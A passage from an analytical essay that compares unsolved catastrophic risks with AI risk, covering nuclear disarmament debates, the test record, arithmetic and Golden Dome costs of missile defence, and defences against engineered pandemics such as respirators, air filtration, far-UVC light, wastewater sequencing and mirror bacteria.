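Nuclear deterrence is also a danger without a known technical solution, so AI is not the only one. Better weapons, shelters and interceptors have not removed the nuclear danger, and some would increase it.

But in the same passage, Wiesner and York wrote that they were optimistic that the dilemma had a solution, and they described the partial test ban of 1963 as a first step towards it. They expected a complete ban to come next, with inspections that would build enough confidence for real disarmament. Someone who thinks AI is uniquely difficult can therefore quote them too, and argue that governments have known what to do about nuclear weapons since 1964 and have lacked only the will.

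Some of the evidence from 2026 fits this reading. Keeping to New START's limits would have required no invention or new theory, since the United States and Russia had lived under them for years. The Arms Control Association also proposes that both countries, China, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces. This measure is well understood too, although China may see little merit in a freeze that left it with 620 warheads and the United States with about 3,700 usable ones.

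Dismantling warheads is also technically easy, if slow. Estimates from SIPRI (2026) imply that American and Russian stocks of retired warheads shrank by about 265 during 2025. At that rate, the two countries would need about 40 years to dismantle all their warheads, though they could presumably go faster with more workshops and workers.

### Does anyone have a design for a disarmed world?

Schelling doubted that eliminating the last warheads would make the world safer. He supported large reductions, but pointed out that the world had no nuclear weapons in 1939 either, and the United States invented, built and used them before the war ended. A state that had once owned them could rebuild them much faster, perhaps in weeks. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his refrigerator's freezer compartment, so he thought a government could hide some from any inspector unless somebody informed on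 it.

He imagined a dozen disarmed states, each with plans to rearm at the first sign of war and a list of the others' laboratories to attack. The first state to get a few bombs could use them to destroy its rivals' programmes or force those rivals to surrender. In his words, "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis". As in the table for vulnerable forces, whoever moved first would gain the most.

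Schelling had similar doubts about more modest steps, such as the proposal to store warheads away from their missiles so that nobody can launch in haste. An enemy could then disable a missile by destroying the missile, the warhead store or the road between them. He didn't claim that such problems were insoluble, but he complained that strategists had spent decades working out how to keep armed states from attacking one another in a panic, and that he knew of nobody doing the same work for disarmed states.

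The political scientist Scott Sagan, who supports disarmament, accepted that these concerns were legitimate. *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament* (Sagan, 2009) argues that the ability to rearm could also keep the peace, because each state would know that if it rushed to build a bomb, others would probably follow. Sagan expected governments to punish cheating more severely than they do now, since they could no longer rely on their own arsenals to deter it. He granted that nobody could guarantee leaders wise enough for this to work, but a world full of nuclear weapons also needs wise leaders, and a mistake there would do far more damage.

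Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied to Schelling more confidently. He argued that a handful of bombs can destroy cities but can't defeat armies, so the first state to rearm would gain less than Schelling feared. He also thought the nuclear powers would never disarm until they had better relations and a reliable way of enforcing disarmament, and that these would remove most of the temptation to rearm. But good relations can end. The United States and Russia were still holding talks on nuclear stability shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, after which the United States broke them off.

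Schelling's case is also weaker today, because he compared a nervous disarmed world with the "nuclear quiet" of 2009, when he saw no sign of an arms race among the existing nuclear powers and good prospects for deep American and Russian cuts. In May 2025, by contrast, India attacked Pakistani bases that probably had nuclear roles, and SIPRI reports that both sides then took steps to avoid escalation.

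Sagan's argument shows that a disarmed world might be stable, but he didn't claim to have a finished plan for one. Such a plan would have to specify how inspectors could find a few kilograms of hidden plutonium, which laboratories each country could keep, who would act against a cheat, and what would happen if two former nuclear powers went to war. Governments have not agreed on the answers. Political will may be nearly all that is missing for a freeze or a return to the old limits, but governments also lack a political design for the final step to zero.

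This makes the nuclear problem more like the AI problem than Hinton's remarks about climate change would suggest. People can list measures that would reduce either risk, but they have no agreed way to eliminate it. The gaps differ because designing a treaty requires a theory of how frightened governments behave, and people have centuries of experience with such governments but none with a superintelligence.

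On the four levels of solution, a purely technical answer to nuclear war is at best possible in principle, in the weak sense that no law of nature forbids a perfect defence. Deterrence has operated at full scale and held through real emergencies, including the Berlin and Cuban crises, but it leaves the danger in place and may have succeeded partly through luck. Disarmament has worked at small scale. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and then let international inspectors check, though it had no nuclear-armed rival. For states with such rivals, a stable world without nuclear weapons has not got past the first level.

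## Missile defence after more than six decades of work

If governments won't give up their nuclear missiles, and deterrence might fail, the remaining technical option is to shoot the missiles down in flight. The United States has been working on missile defence since 1957. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists and weapons specialists, puts the cost so far at about $400 billion in 2020 prices. Most of the money went on stopping intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can fly more than 5,500 kilometres. The panel concluded that nobody has yet shown that any of these systems works against a realistic ICBM attack.

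The panel considered only an easy version of the problem, whether the United States could stop one missile from North Korea or ten launched in quick succession. It left out Russia and China, which have larger and more sophisticated forces. It judged that American defences could do little against either North Korean attack, and that this would probably still be true in 15 years.

### Three chances to stop a missile

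A North Korean ICBM would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston, and defenders could try to stop it in any of three phases.

In the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, the missile's engines are still burning. Striking then has advantages, because the exhaust is bright and the missile usually hasn't yet released its warhead or any decoys, objects meant to confuse the defence. But it is hard to get an interceptor there in time. An interceptor is a rocket carrying a kill vehicle, a small craft that destroys its target by ramming it.

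The panel worked out how long defenders would have to intercept two North Korean missiles. They would need about 65 seconds after launch to calculate where to aim at the older, liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15, and would have to hit it by about 260 seconds to protect the whole country, which leaves 195 seconds for the interceptor's flight. The newer Hwasong-18 burns solid fuel and finishes its boost much sooner, so defenders could fire after 45 seconds but would have to hit it by 145. In those 100 seconds, an interceptor with a top speed of 5 kilometres per second could travel at most 500 kilometres. Ships and drones would have to wait 100 to 200 kilometres off the coast to stay clear of North Korean defences, while the missile headed inland over China. The panel found no safe position from which ships or drones could protect Boston against a Hwasong-18 fired from north-central North Korea.

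These timings assume that defenders fire almost automatically, without stopping to check that the launch is an attack. Even a successful hit might leave the nuclear warhead intact, which could then fall short and explode in China, Russia or Canada.

In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Defenders have time for more than one shot, but they have to find the warhead among the objects travelling with it. An attacker can release metal-coated plastic balloons that look like a warhead to radar and heat sensors, or put the warhead inside a balloon too, so that defenders see only balloons. In the atmosphere, the balloons would quickly fall behind the heavy warhead, but space has no air to slow them, so they follow the same path. The kill vehicle's sensors first detect these objects as points of light about a minute before impact, and can't distinguish their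 shapes until the last few seconds.

An attacker could also blind the radars. A one-megaton warhead exploding 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 kilometres wide, and radars would have difficulty tracking anything behind it. The largest device North Korea has tested was probably no more than a quarter as powerful, but the panel still thinks the country could set off such explosions and that they could defeat any midcourse defence now planned.

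The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, less than a minute before it reaches its target. The air strips away light decoys, but only in about the last ten seconds. Interceptors therefore have to be close to what they protect, and each group can cover only an area such as a city or a military base.

### Eleven hits in twenty tests

Ground-based Midcourse Defense is the only system deployed to protect the continental United States from ICBMs. It has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. The system hit its target in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and February 2025, when the panel last revised its study.

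The Pentagon scripted those tests and designed them to succeed. CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* notes that in the first successful one, in 1999, the interceptor relied on data from the test range rather than the system's own sensors. The physicists add that every success came at a time of day when the sun lit the target against a dark background. Only two tests used a target with the range of an ICBM. When testers included decoys, they made them much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor beforehand to use the difference. As of 2021 no test had included complex decoys, and the system has never faced several attacking missiles at once.

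Each missile defence test costs $200 million to $300 million, and a public failure makes the system look useless, so officials have reasons to keep tests rare and easy. They have run fewer than one a year, whereas the US Navy test-fires its Trident missile about five times a year.

The Pentagon's own testing office is more favourable, saying the system has shown it can defend the country from a small number of missiles with simple decoys, provided all its sensors are available. The panel accepts that the system may offer some protection against such an attack, but doubts that a North Korean attack would be so simple. American intelligence agencies predicted in 1999 that countries like North Korea would have decoys by the time they tested ICBMs. In June 2024 North Korea tested what it said was a missile with three warheads and a decoy, though the test probably failed.

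Defences against shorter-range missiles, which optimists sometimes cite, have an easier task than defences against nuclear-armed ICBMs. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. Around half failed on their own, and the panel estimates that Israel and its allies stopped 60 to 80 per cent of the rest. About ten hit their targets and did little damage, so people could reasonably call the defence a success. But if just one of those ten had carried a nuclear warhead to a city, the result would have been a catastrophe. ICBM warheads also travel more than twice as fast, and most of Israel's interceptors work inside the atmosphere, where light decoys don't help the attacker.

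### The arithmetic of interception

The test record suggests that each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If defenders fire four at one warhead, the chance that all four miss is 0.45⁴, or about 4 per cent, so they stop the warhead about 96 per cent of the time. The chance of stopping ten warheads out of ten is 0.959¹⁰, or about 66 per cent. In about one attack in three, at least one warhead would get through, and a single warhead could kill a million people in a large city.

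Defenders plan to fire four or five interceptors at every object that might be a warhead. At four each, the 44 interceptors cover 11 objects, decoys included. If there are more objects, defenders have to fire fewer at each. The table shows what happens when they spread 40 interceptors evenly over ten warheads and a number of perfect decoys.

| Decoys per warhead | Objects | Interceptors per object | Chance of stopping all ten warheads | Average number that get through |
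|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 66% | 0.4 |
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 40 | 1 | 0.3% | 4.5 |

These figures hold only if one interceptor's failure doesn't make another's more likely. The panel warns that extra interceptors won't help if they all share a design flaw or all mistake the same balloon for the warhead. If a shared fault made every interceptor miss in one attack out of five, no number of them could stop a warhead more than 80 per cent of the time. The 55 per cent is also only a rough guide, since 20 tests are few and real attackers would try to avoid interception.

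Better engineering could solve part of the problem. Without decoys, raising the hit rate from 55 to 68 per cent, which careful development might well achieve, would raise the chance of stopping all ten warheads from 66 to 90 per cent. But with three decoys per warhead, even a 90 per cent hit rate would give only about a 35 per cent chance of stopping all ten. Defenders mainly lack a way to tell warheads from decoys, and the panel says the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, has made little progress on this.

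### Interceptors in orbit

Satellites could avoid the geographical problem of the boost phase, because their orbits take them over North Korea and China. But each satellite spends most of its time over other parts of the Earth, so defenders need a great many to be sure that one is always in range. If North Korea launches ten missiles within about three minutes, they need ten in range at once. The panel's minimum numbers are:

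| Missile | Interceptors needed to face one | Interceptors needed to face ten |
|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 4,000 |
| Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 16,000 |

Because the Hwasong-18 burns for much less time, an interceptor can reach it from only about half as far away. Each interceptor therefore covers about a quarter of the area, so defenders need about four times as many.

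The panel made assumptions that favour the defence: the interceptors never fail, the attacker uses no tricks, Alaska and the northernmost cities are left unprotected, and the defenders fire without taking any time to decide. Allowing them 30 seconds to decide would raise the largest figure from 16,000 to about 36,000.

The panel estimated that an attacker could add a missile for about $20 million, and that the defender would have to spend roughly 1,000 times as much to match it. That estimate relied on older prices, and private companies have since made launches much cheaper. The panel accepts that this could cut the cost of the interceptors tenfold or more. After a tenfold cut, the defender would still have to spend about 100 times as much as the attacker.

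### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national defence against missile attacks "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which would include Russia and China. The programme is now called Golden Dome. Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that he priced it at $175 billion and expected it to be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029.

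The aims have since become more modest. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that in September General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, gave priority to two threats, a surprise strike on the country's leaders and an attack by a rogue state. The first stage, due in 2028, will mostly connect existing systems. The second, due in 2035, will rely on new technology such as directed-energy weapons. In November the Pentagon was keeping to both dates, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

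Tests of Golden Dome have begun, but none that officials have described so far checks whether the system can tell a warhead from a good decoy, which is the hardest part. Officials revealed the first two large tests in August, and DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that they checked software and the links that carry data from sensors to weapons. The deputy director says the command system "passed with flying colors", though the Pentagon has released few details. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests of data links and propulsion for space-based interceptors, and flight tests are due to start in 2027.

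The cost is in dispute. Guetlein puts it at $185 billion over ten years. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system matching the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Developing and buying the system would account for just over $1 trillion of that, with about 70 per cent of this smaller sum going on interceptors in space. The CBO used its own design because the Pentagon hadn't released details of what it would build, according to the CBO's summary in Criminal Law Library Blog's *CBO* (2026).

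The CBO's design has 7,800 satellites, each costing $22 million. They would orbit so low that air resistance would limit them to five years of service, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, so the government would have to buy about 31,000 of them over 20 years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that this design would let the space layer engage up to ten ICBMs at once. The CBO's figure of 7,800 satellites falls between the physicists' figures of 4,000 and 16,000.

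The design includes 180 long-range ground-based interceptors at three sites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO’s Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate*. With four fired at each object, they could cover 45 objects instead of 11. But ten missiles, each carrying one warhead and four good decoys, would present 50 objects.

Guetlein replies that the CBO "is not estimating what I'm building", according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. He may well be right, because the two figures cover different periods and probably very different systems. But if so, the $185 billion would presumably buy much less than the president ordered. The CBO says even the $1.2 trillion system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. The Pentagon could help settle the argument by explaining its plans, but the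 CBO's head of national security analysis says the Pentagon has refused his office's requests for briefings.

### The case for a partial defence

Supporters of missile defence can accept most of this and still want a defence. The Biden administration's 2022 review of missile defence, which the physicists quote, argued for a limited defence without promising that it would stop every warhead. The review said such a defence reassures allies that an enemy can't blackmail the United States, prevents small attacks meant to coerce the country, and makes an attacker unsure of success. If deterrence fails, the defence may save many lives.

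The arithmetic partly supports them. Even in the worst row of the table, the interceptors stop more than half the warheads on average, which could save several million people. Against a single crude missile, or one launched by accident, a 96 per cent chance of success would be very valuable. A thin defence may also help where deterrence is weak. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) notes that Washington considers North Korea more likely than Russia or China to behave irrationally, and so less likely to be deterred by the threat of retaliation.

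But an enemy can respond by building more missiles or better decoys, usually for much less than the defence costs. The interceptors now in service cost about $70 million each, so firing four at one extra object, which may be only a decoy balloon, costs $280 million. The CBO also thinks its hypothetical system might deter small attacks but encourage larger ones, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. The physicists say American defences are already giving China a reason to enlarge its arsenal, and a stronger shield can make deterrence less stable for the reasons Wiesner and York gave in 1964.

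The supporters' argument is a reasonable case for having some missile defence, but it doesn't make missile defence a solution to nuclear war. The 2022 review itself says the United States will continue to rely on deterrence against Russian and Chinese missiles.

### Plenty of will and no solution

The history of missile defence suggests that governments need more than political will to end the older dangers. In 2002 President George W. Bush ordered a working defence by 2004. To meet the deadline, the Pentagon exempted the programme from its usual rule of flight-testing weapons before buying them. Contractors installed most of the interceptors before their model had passed any intercept test. The Missile Defense Agency then made seven major attempts in 15 years to fix the kill vehicle, and cancelled the last of them in 2019. Political will did some harm here, because it pushed engineers to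 build interceptors before they knew how to make them work.

A defender of the programme could argue that the political will to build missile defences was weaker than it looks. A treaty with Moscow allowed only small defences between 1972 and 2002, and later American policy aimed only at limited attacks. In 2012 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended a complete redesign with better radars and time to check the result of each shot before firing again. The Pentagon preferred to improve its existing system. Congress is now arguing about how to pay for Golden Dome, and Guetlein warned in August that the programme might run out of money.

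These are fair explanations of why the United States has only 44 interceptors and why so many have missed, but they don't explain why nobody can reliably tell a warhead from good decoys. The treaty limited what each side could deploy, but scientists kept studying the decoy problem while it was in force. The National Academies thought their redesign would handle decoys better, and it might have, but nobody has built it. Money could buy more interceptors, better radars and probably a decent defence against a few crude missiles, but it has not yet produced protection from an enemy who responds to each improvement.

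Interceptors have repeatedly hit warheads in space in tests, which puts that task past the second of the four levels of solution. Defence against one or two simple missiles may have reached the third level, if the Pentagon's testing office is right. Defence against ten missiles with good decoys is still between the first and second levels, because the parts exist but nobody has shown that they can find the warhead among them. A shield against a full Russian attack has not got past the first level. No version has reached the fourth, because nobody has ever had to stop a real ICBM.

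## Defences against fast-spreading engineered pathogens

A ballistic missile arrives within an hour, but a new virus takes weeks or months to spread around the world, so governments have some time to organise a defence. Because cases multiply, most infections happen near the end of that period, and a government that waits until the outbreak looks serious has already lost most of its time.

### The arithmetic of doubling

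Suppose 100 people have caught a new virus and the total number of cases doubles every three days. It takes just over 26 doublings to get from 100 people to the world's 8.2 billion, so if nothing slowed the virus, it would reach everyone in about 79 days. A vaccine ready on day 100 would be three weeks too late. If cases doubled every six days instead, about 10 million people would have caught the virus by day 100, and the vaccine could still protect almost everyone else.

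No epidemic follows this formula to the end, because infected people run out of others to infect and frightened people stay at home. But the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus came close. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) reports that it infected a quarter of North Americans and nearly half of Europeans within 100 days of scientists sequencing it in South Africa. A deliberate release could begin in several places, rather than in a single region as Omicron did.

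A fairly modest cut in transmission greatly slows an epidemic. Suppose people pass the virus on five days after catching it and cases double every three days. Each person then infects about 3.2 others. If masks or cleaner air cut that by 44 per cent, to 1.8, cases would double every six days. A cut of just over two thirds would bring the number below 1, and the epidemic would shrink. Defences that are far from perfect can therefore keep most people uninfected until a vaccine arrives.

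### Vaccines in 100 days

Governments rely mainly on medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests). Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks this is a mistake. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he accepts that scientists can now design a vaccine within a day of reading a virus's genome. But testing, approving, making and delivering it take far longer. Drug companies and governments took 586 days to develop COVID-19 vaccines and get them to a billion people.

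The 100 Days Mission is an international effort to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days after a pandemic threat is identified. In January 2026, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, the mission's independent monitor, warned in *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* that the world's readiness was becoming "increasingly fragile". Health Policy Watch's *Geopolitical Risk Is Undermining Global Pandemic Preparedness* reports that the target cannot be met in many areas, mostly for financial reasons: investment is falling, a few funders provide most of the money, and governments made large cuts to health and research budgets in 2025. The Secretariat will operate only until March 2027, according to GloPID-R (2026), a network of research funders.

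Governments could reverse the cuts, so political will is part of what is missing. But money doesn't guarantee a vaccine, as the long search for one against HIV has shown, and 100 days may be too long even if every step succeeds. The American government aims to make a vaccine widely available to its residents within 130 days of sequencing a new virus. In the first example, even if scientists sequenced the virus when only 100 people had it, a vaccine that became available on day 130 would come seven weeks after everyone had caught the virus.

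### Two kinds of pandemic

Esvelt wants defences that work against any pathogen, because he thinks a skilled attacker could get round known vaccines and drugs. His plan has three parts: delay, detect and defend. Delay means keeping dangerous knowledge and materials away from people who would misuse them, for example through a treaty against experiments that identify new pandemic viruses and the DNA screening that governments have been slow to require. Detect means noticing any outbreak early. Defend means preventing nearly all infections while keeping food, water, power, policing and health care running until the virus has died out.

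Gopal, Esvelt and their colleagues later described two kinds of pandemic that such a scheme has to cope with. In a Wildfire pandemic, a highly lethal virus spreads so easily that it infects most of the essential workers who maintain food, water, power and policing. Society breaks down if too many of them die or refuse to go to work. In a Stealth pandemic, a virus with mild symptoms or none infects most of the world and causes severe illness years later, as an airborne version of HIV would.

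Nothing like either pandemic has happened, and Esvelt wrote in 2022 that nobody yet knew of a credible candidate for a new pandemic virus. Estimates of their likelihood are based on very little evidence. The distinction still helps in judging defences, because people would behave very differently in each. In a Wildfire pandemic everyone would know about the danger, and workers would need protection good enough that they were willing to leave the house. In a Stealth pandemic nobody would feel ill and many people would not believe the warnings, so the most useful defences would be those that work without the public's cooperation.

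### Respirators

A respirator filters a familiar virus and an unknown one in the same way. The N95, the common disposable type, has material that should stop 95 per cent of very small particles, but air also leaks in around the edges. Gopal and colleagues cite measurements in which N95s stopped 79 to 90 per cent of coronavirus particles when worn correctly, and 57 to 86 per cent when worn loosely. An elastomeric respirator has a reusable rubber or silicone facepiece with replaceable filters, and usually seals better. A powered respirator blows filtered air into the mask, so leaks tend to flow outwards.

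N95s have performed less well in trials than their filter material would suggest. One of the largest trials, in 2013, involved 1,669 health workers in 19 Beijing hospitals. *Mechanisms Matter* reports that 17.1 per cent of those in surgical masks developed a respiratory illness, compared with 11.8 per cent of those who wore N95s only for risky procedures and 7.2 per cent of those who wore them throughout their shifts. But laboratory tests confirmed viral infections in 3.3 per cent of the surgical-mask group and 2.2 per cent of the group that always wore N95s, a much smaller gap, and influenza was slightly more common in the N95 group.

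The review *Masking for COVID-19 and other respiratory viral infections* describes a pooled analysis of five trials, which found a statistically non-significant trend in favour of N95s over simpler masks. In two North American trials, staff wore N95s only around patients with symptoms, and the masks made no difference. Nobody had published a randomised trial comparing N95s with no mask at all.

In 18 COVID-19 outbreaks in hospital wards, *Minimising the duration of N95 respirator use during hospital SARS-CoV-2 outbreaks* found about 72 per cent fewer new infections where everyone wore N95s than where they wore surgical masks. But the masks were not assigned at random, and the N95 outbreaks happened later on average, when more people had some immunity.

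How well an N95 mask protects depends a lot on how it is worn. *Assessment of Proficiency of N95 Mask Donning Among the General Public*, a survey in Singapore, found that only 90 of 714 people put one on correctly. Reading the instruction leaflet made no significant difference, but people with earlier training were about twice as likely to get it right.

None of these studies tested Esvelt's scenario, in which well-equipped workers believe that one infection could kill them and therefore never take off their masks near other people. Nobody could ethically run that trial. Factories already make all three types of respirator, so the immediate need is to buy them and train people to use them. Powered respirators also need design work, because current models are expensive, noisy and often uncomfortable.

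### Air filtration

Fans can push the air in a room through a high-efficiency (HEPA) filter, which removes at least 99.97 per cent of particles. If an infected person breathes out virus at a steady rate and the air is well mixed, doubling the supply of clean air roughly halves the amount of virus in the air. An aircraft cabin gets more than 20 complete changes of air an hour, so a room of the same size with two changes an hour would hold about ten times as much virus.

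Esvelt points out that people were considerably safer from COVID-19 on aircraft than in other indoor places, though airlines also made passengers wear masks for much of the pandemic. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who then ran the biosecurity programme at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a more extreme example in his October 2025 essay *The Four Pillars*. David Vetter, a boy born with almost no immune system, lived for 12 years in a sterile room and a plastic enclosure with filtered air.

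Filtration works if there is enough of it, but few buildings have nearly enough. Ventilating a building as well as an aircraft is expensive and often noisy, and a filter can't catch virus that travels straight from one person's mouth to the face of somebody nearby. Finland and Switzerland have shelters with filtered air for all their citizens, who make up about 0.2 per cent of the world's population by Snyder-Beattie's calculation.

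He would like researchers to find out whether everybody else could improvise protection. A household might turn insulation into a crude filter and use the furnace fan to push air through it, so that clean air flows out through the gaps in the walls and keeps dirty air from getting in. His goal is for randomly chosen people to refit a building within two weeks and cut the pathogens inside by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. He calls the idea speculative. Offices and hospitals mainly need to buy equipment, but researchers still have to test whether improvised protection would work in ordinary homes.

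### Far-ultraviolet light

Ordinary germicidal lamps give off ultraviolet light that damages skin and eyes as well as microbes, so installers point them at the ceiling or run them in empty rooms. Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, has a shorter wavelength, typically 222 nanometres. Proteins absorb it so strongly that it hardly gets past the outermost layer of the skin or the film of tears on the eye, but viruses and bacteria are small enough for it to reach their genetic material. Far-UVC lamps can therefore run in occupied rooms. The review *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* reports no acute effects on skin or eyes.

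According to Esvelt, each dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre inactivates about 90 per cent of the pathogens it reaches. An American professional body recommends that skin receive no more than about 480 millijoules per square centimetre a day. Over eight hours, that is one millijoule a minute, so a lamp running at the limit would take a minute or two to inactivate 90 per cent of the virus in the air. Aircraft ventilation takes about seven minutes to remove as much. Esvelt hopes for lamps that do this in seconds, but they would have to be several times brighter than the limit allows for people who stay in the room all day.

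Raising the limit would require more evidence about safety. In one experiment, hairless mice prone to skin cancer spent 66 weeks under the light with no visible effects. *Far UVC*, a presentation on the website of the US Food and Drug Administration, cites extensive evidence that the light is safe for skin and eyes within current limits. But Esvelt wants to know what level would be safe if every building had the lamps, so that people spent most of their lives under the light.

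It is also unclear whether the lamps prevent much illness. A review by PreMiEr (2026), an American research centre, found that far-UVC can reduce microbes in the air and on surfaces in hospitals, but that most studies were short and took place under controlled conditions. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Danish trial in 12 care homes with 635 residents. Ten homes carried on as usual, one had lamps in its common rooms, and one had them in residents' rooms too. Because only two homes used the lamps and the homes weren't assigned at random, the trial can't separate the effect of the light from other differences between the homes. One of the researchers also works for UV Medico, which makes the lamps.

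There is better evidence for germicidal ultraviolet in general. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection* reports a randomised trial of appliances in the common spaces of care homes, which recorded 596 infections. The researchers found no significant difference when they compared infection rates within each period of the trial, but they found a significant reduction of 12.2 per cent when they modelled the whole trial. If transmission fell by the same proportion everywhere in the earlier example, cases would double every 3.4 days instead of every three, and the virus would reach everyone in 89 days instead of 79. Lamps in every room might reduce transmission much more, since residents in the trial could still infect each other in their bedrooms.

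A larger French trial should provide more evidence. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes how researchers put 848 devices in 12 nursing homes and fitted some with hidden filters that block the light, so that neither staff nor residents can tell which ones work. Until such trials report clear benefits, far-UVC mainly lacks scientific evidence that it works. Esvelt adds that engineers still need to develop more efficient light sources, so a government that wanted to install far-UVC in every building now would also face a production problem.

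### Sequencing wastewater

The usual test for a virus detects a known stretch of genetic code. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage from an airport. Software then compares samples from different days and flags any fragment that is becoming more common at an exponential rate, especially if this is happening in several cities. Every pathogen that spreads around the world has to grow this way, so in principle this method can detect one without anyone knowing its genetic code beforehand.

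Snyder-Beattie's target is to detect any new pathogen by the time 0.1 per cent of people (about eight million) have caught it. If cases double every three days, that leaves about 30 days before everyone is infected. Finding it at 0.01 per cent would add ten days. A month is too short to make a vaccine but long enough to hand out respirators if a country already has them. In a Stealth pandemic, early detection would also give researchers years to look for a treatment before most of the infected fell ill.

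The cost of sequencing is modest by the standards of national defence. Esvelt estimated in 2022 that daily sequencing at all 328 American ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic network at major airports around the world might cost tens of millions. By late 2025, according to *The Four Pillars*, people had begun to pilot sequencing to detect pathogens that take a long time to cause symptoms.

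The main scientific uncertainty is how many people have to be infected before a new virus stands out from everything else in the sewage. Common colds also spread exponentially every winter, so the network would raise many alarms about germs that do little harm, and someone would have to decide which alarms matter. Gopal and colleagues propose recruiting respected scientists and doctors in advance to decide within days. They admit that elected politicians would be unlikely to order expensive measures while nobody was in hospital. Better sequencing can't solve this problem, because acting early depends on whether people trust the warning.

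### Mirror life

The hardest case for all these defences is mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet. Many biological molecules could come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed building blocks and its DNA from right-handed ones. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite form for each.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that creating mirror bacteria could be disastrous (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They explained that immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, and might respond only weakly to mirror bacteria. The viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect them either. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They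 called their analysis uncertain, and most had at first doubted the danger.

The scientists considered medical and agricultural defences, including mirror-image antibiotics and resistant crops, and judged them very unlikely to be enough. An antibiotic might save some patients, but nobody could treat all the world's soil, rivers and wild animals. They also rejected building safeguards into the bacteria, because accidents happen even in the most secure laboratories. They recommended that nobody create mirror life unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. Abstaining gives up little at present, because the scientists saw few benefits in mirror bacteria and wanted research to continue on individual mirror molecules, some of which may make good drugs.

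Some of those who signed the warning had spent years working towards mirror life, as two of them recall in Think Global Health's *Mirror Life*. They expect somebody could build it within 10 to 30 years. Most experts seem to accept the warning. The title of Ireland (2026), *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed it and who says that pretty much everyone agrees. But Ireland reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than it sounds, and that scientists have to decide where useful research on mirror molecules should stop. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reports that some scientists are pushing to ban such research or at least restrict it heavily.

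The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, wants early safeguards. Its *Risky Business* points out that people might be unable to detect an escaped mirror organism, let alone stop it. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports possible progress on detection, but a warning would be of limited use without a treatment.

Respirators and filters would stop mirror bacteria as well as ordinary ones, but people would need them in many more places. Snyder-Beattie notes that the bacteria might persist in soil and dust, so avoiding infected people would not be enough. Everyone would need clean buildings to eat and sleep in, and anyone who went outside might need better masks than he recommends for other pandemics.

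### How far a stockpile would go

For those other pandemics, Snyder-Beattie thinks that equipment already on sale would help a lot if governments bought it. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him about the plan, reports that his team expects the plan to at least halve the worst biological risks. He considers elastomeric respirators the best value. They cost less than $50, work for six months without new filters and last more than ten years in storage. He estimates that the United States could keep its infrastructure running by protecting 12 to 45 million workers while everyone else stayed at home. At $50 each, 40 million respirators would cost $2 billion.

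The United States has mostly bought disposable masks instead of reusable respirators. In 2022 its national stockpile held about 540 million disposable N95s, which 50 million essential workers would use up in about ten days, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*. An equivalent supply of reusable respirators would take up 1.5 per cent of the warehouse space. In April 2025 researchers were still urging Congress to fund a supply of reusable respirators. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Reusable Respirators to Protect Workers at Risk During Emergencies* (2025) warned that manufacturers can take months to increase supplies of disposable masks in an emergency, when every country wants them from the same few factories.

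The dispute is about how well reusable respirators would protect people. Engineers measure this with a protection factor, the concentration of particles outside the mask divided by the concentration inside. Snyder-Beattie says that elastomeric respirators typically have a factor above 100. Gopal and colleagues say that most users would not get even 10, because the masks need individual fitting. They say this is not feasible for millions of workers and often fails anyway. American workplace rules assume a factor of 10, even for employers who run a full safety programme.

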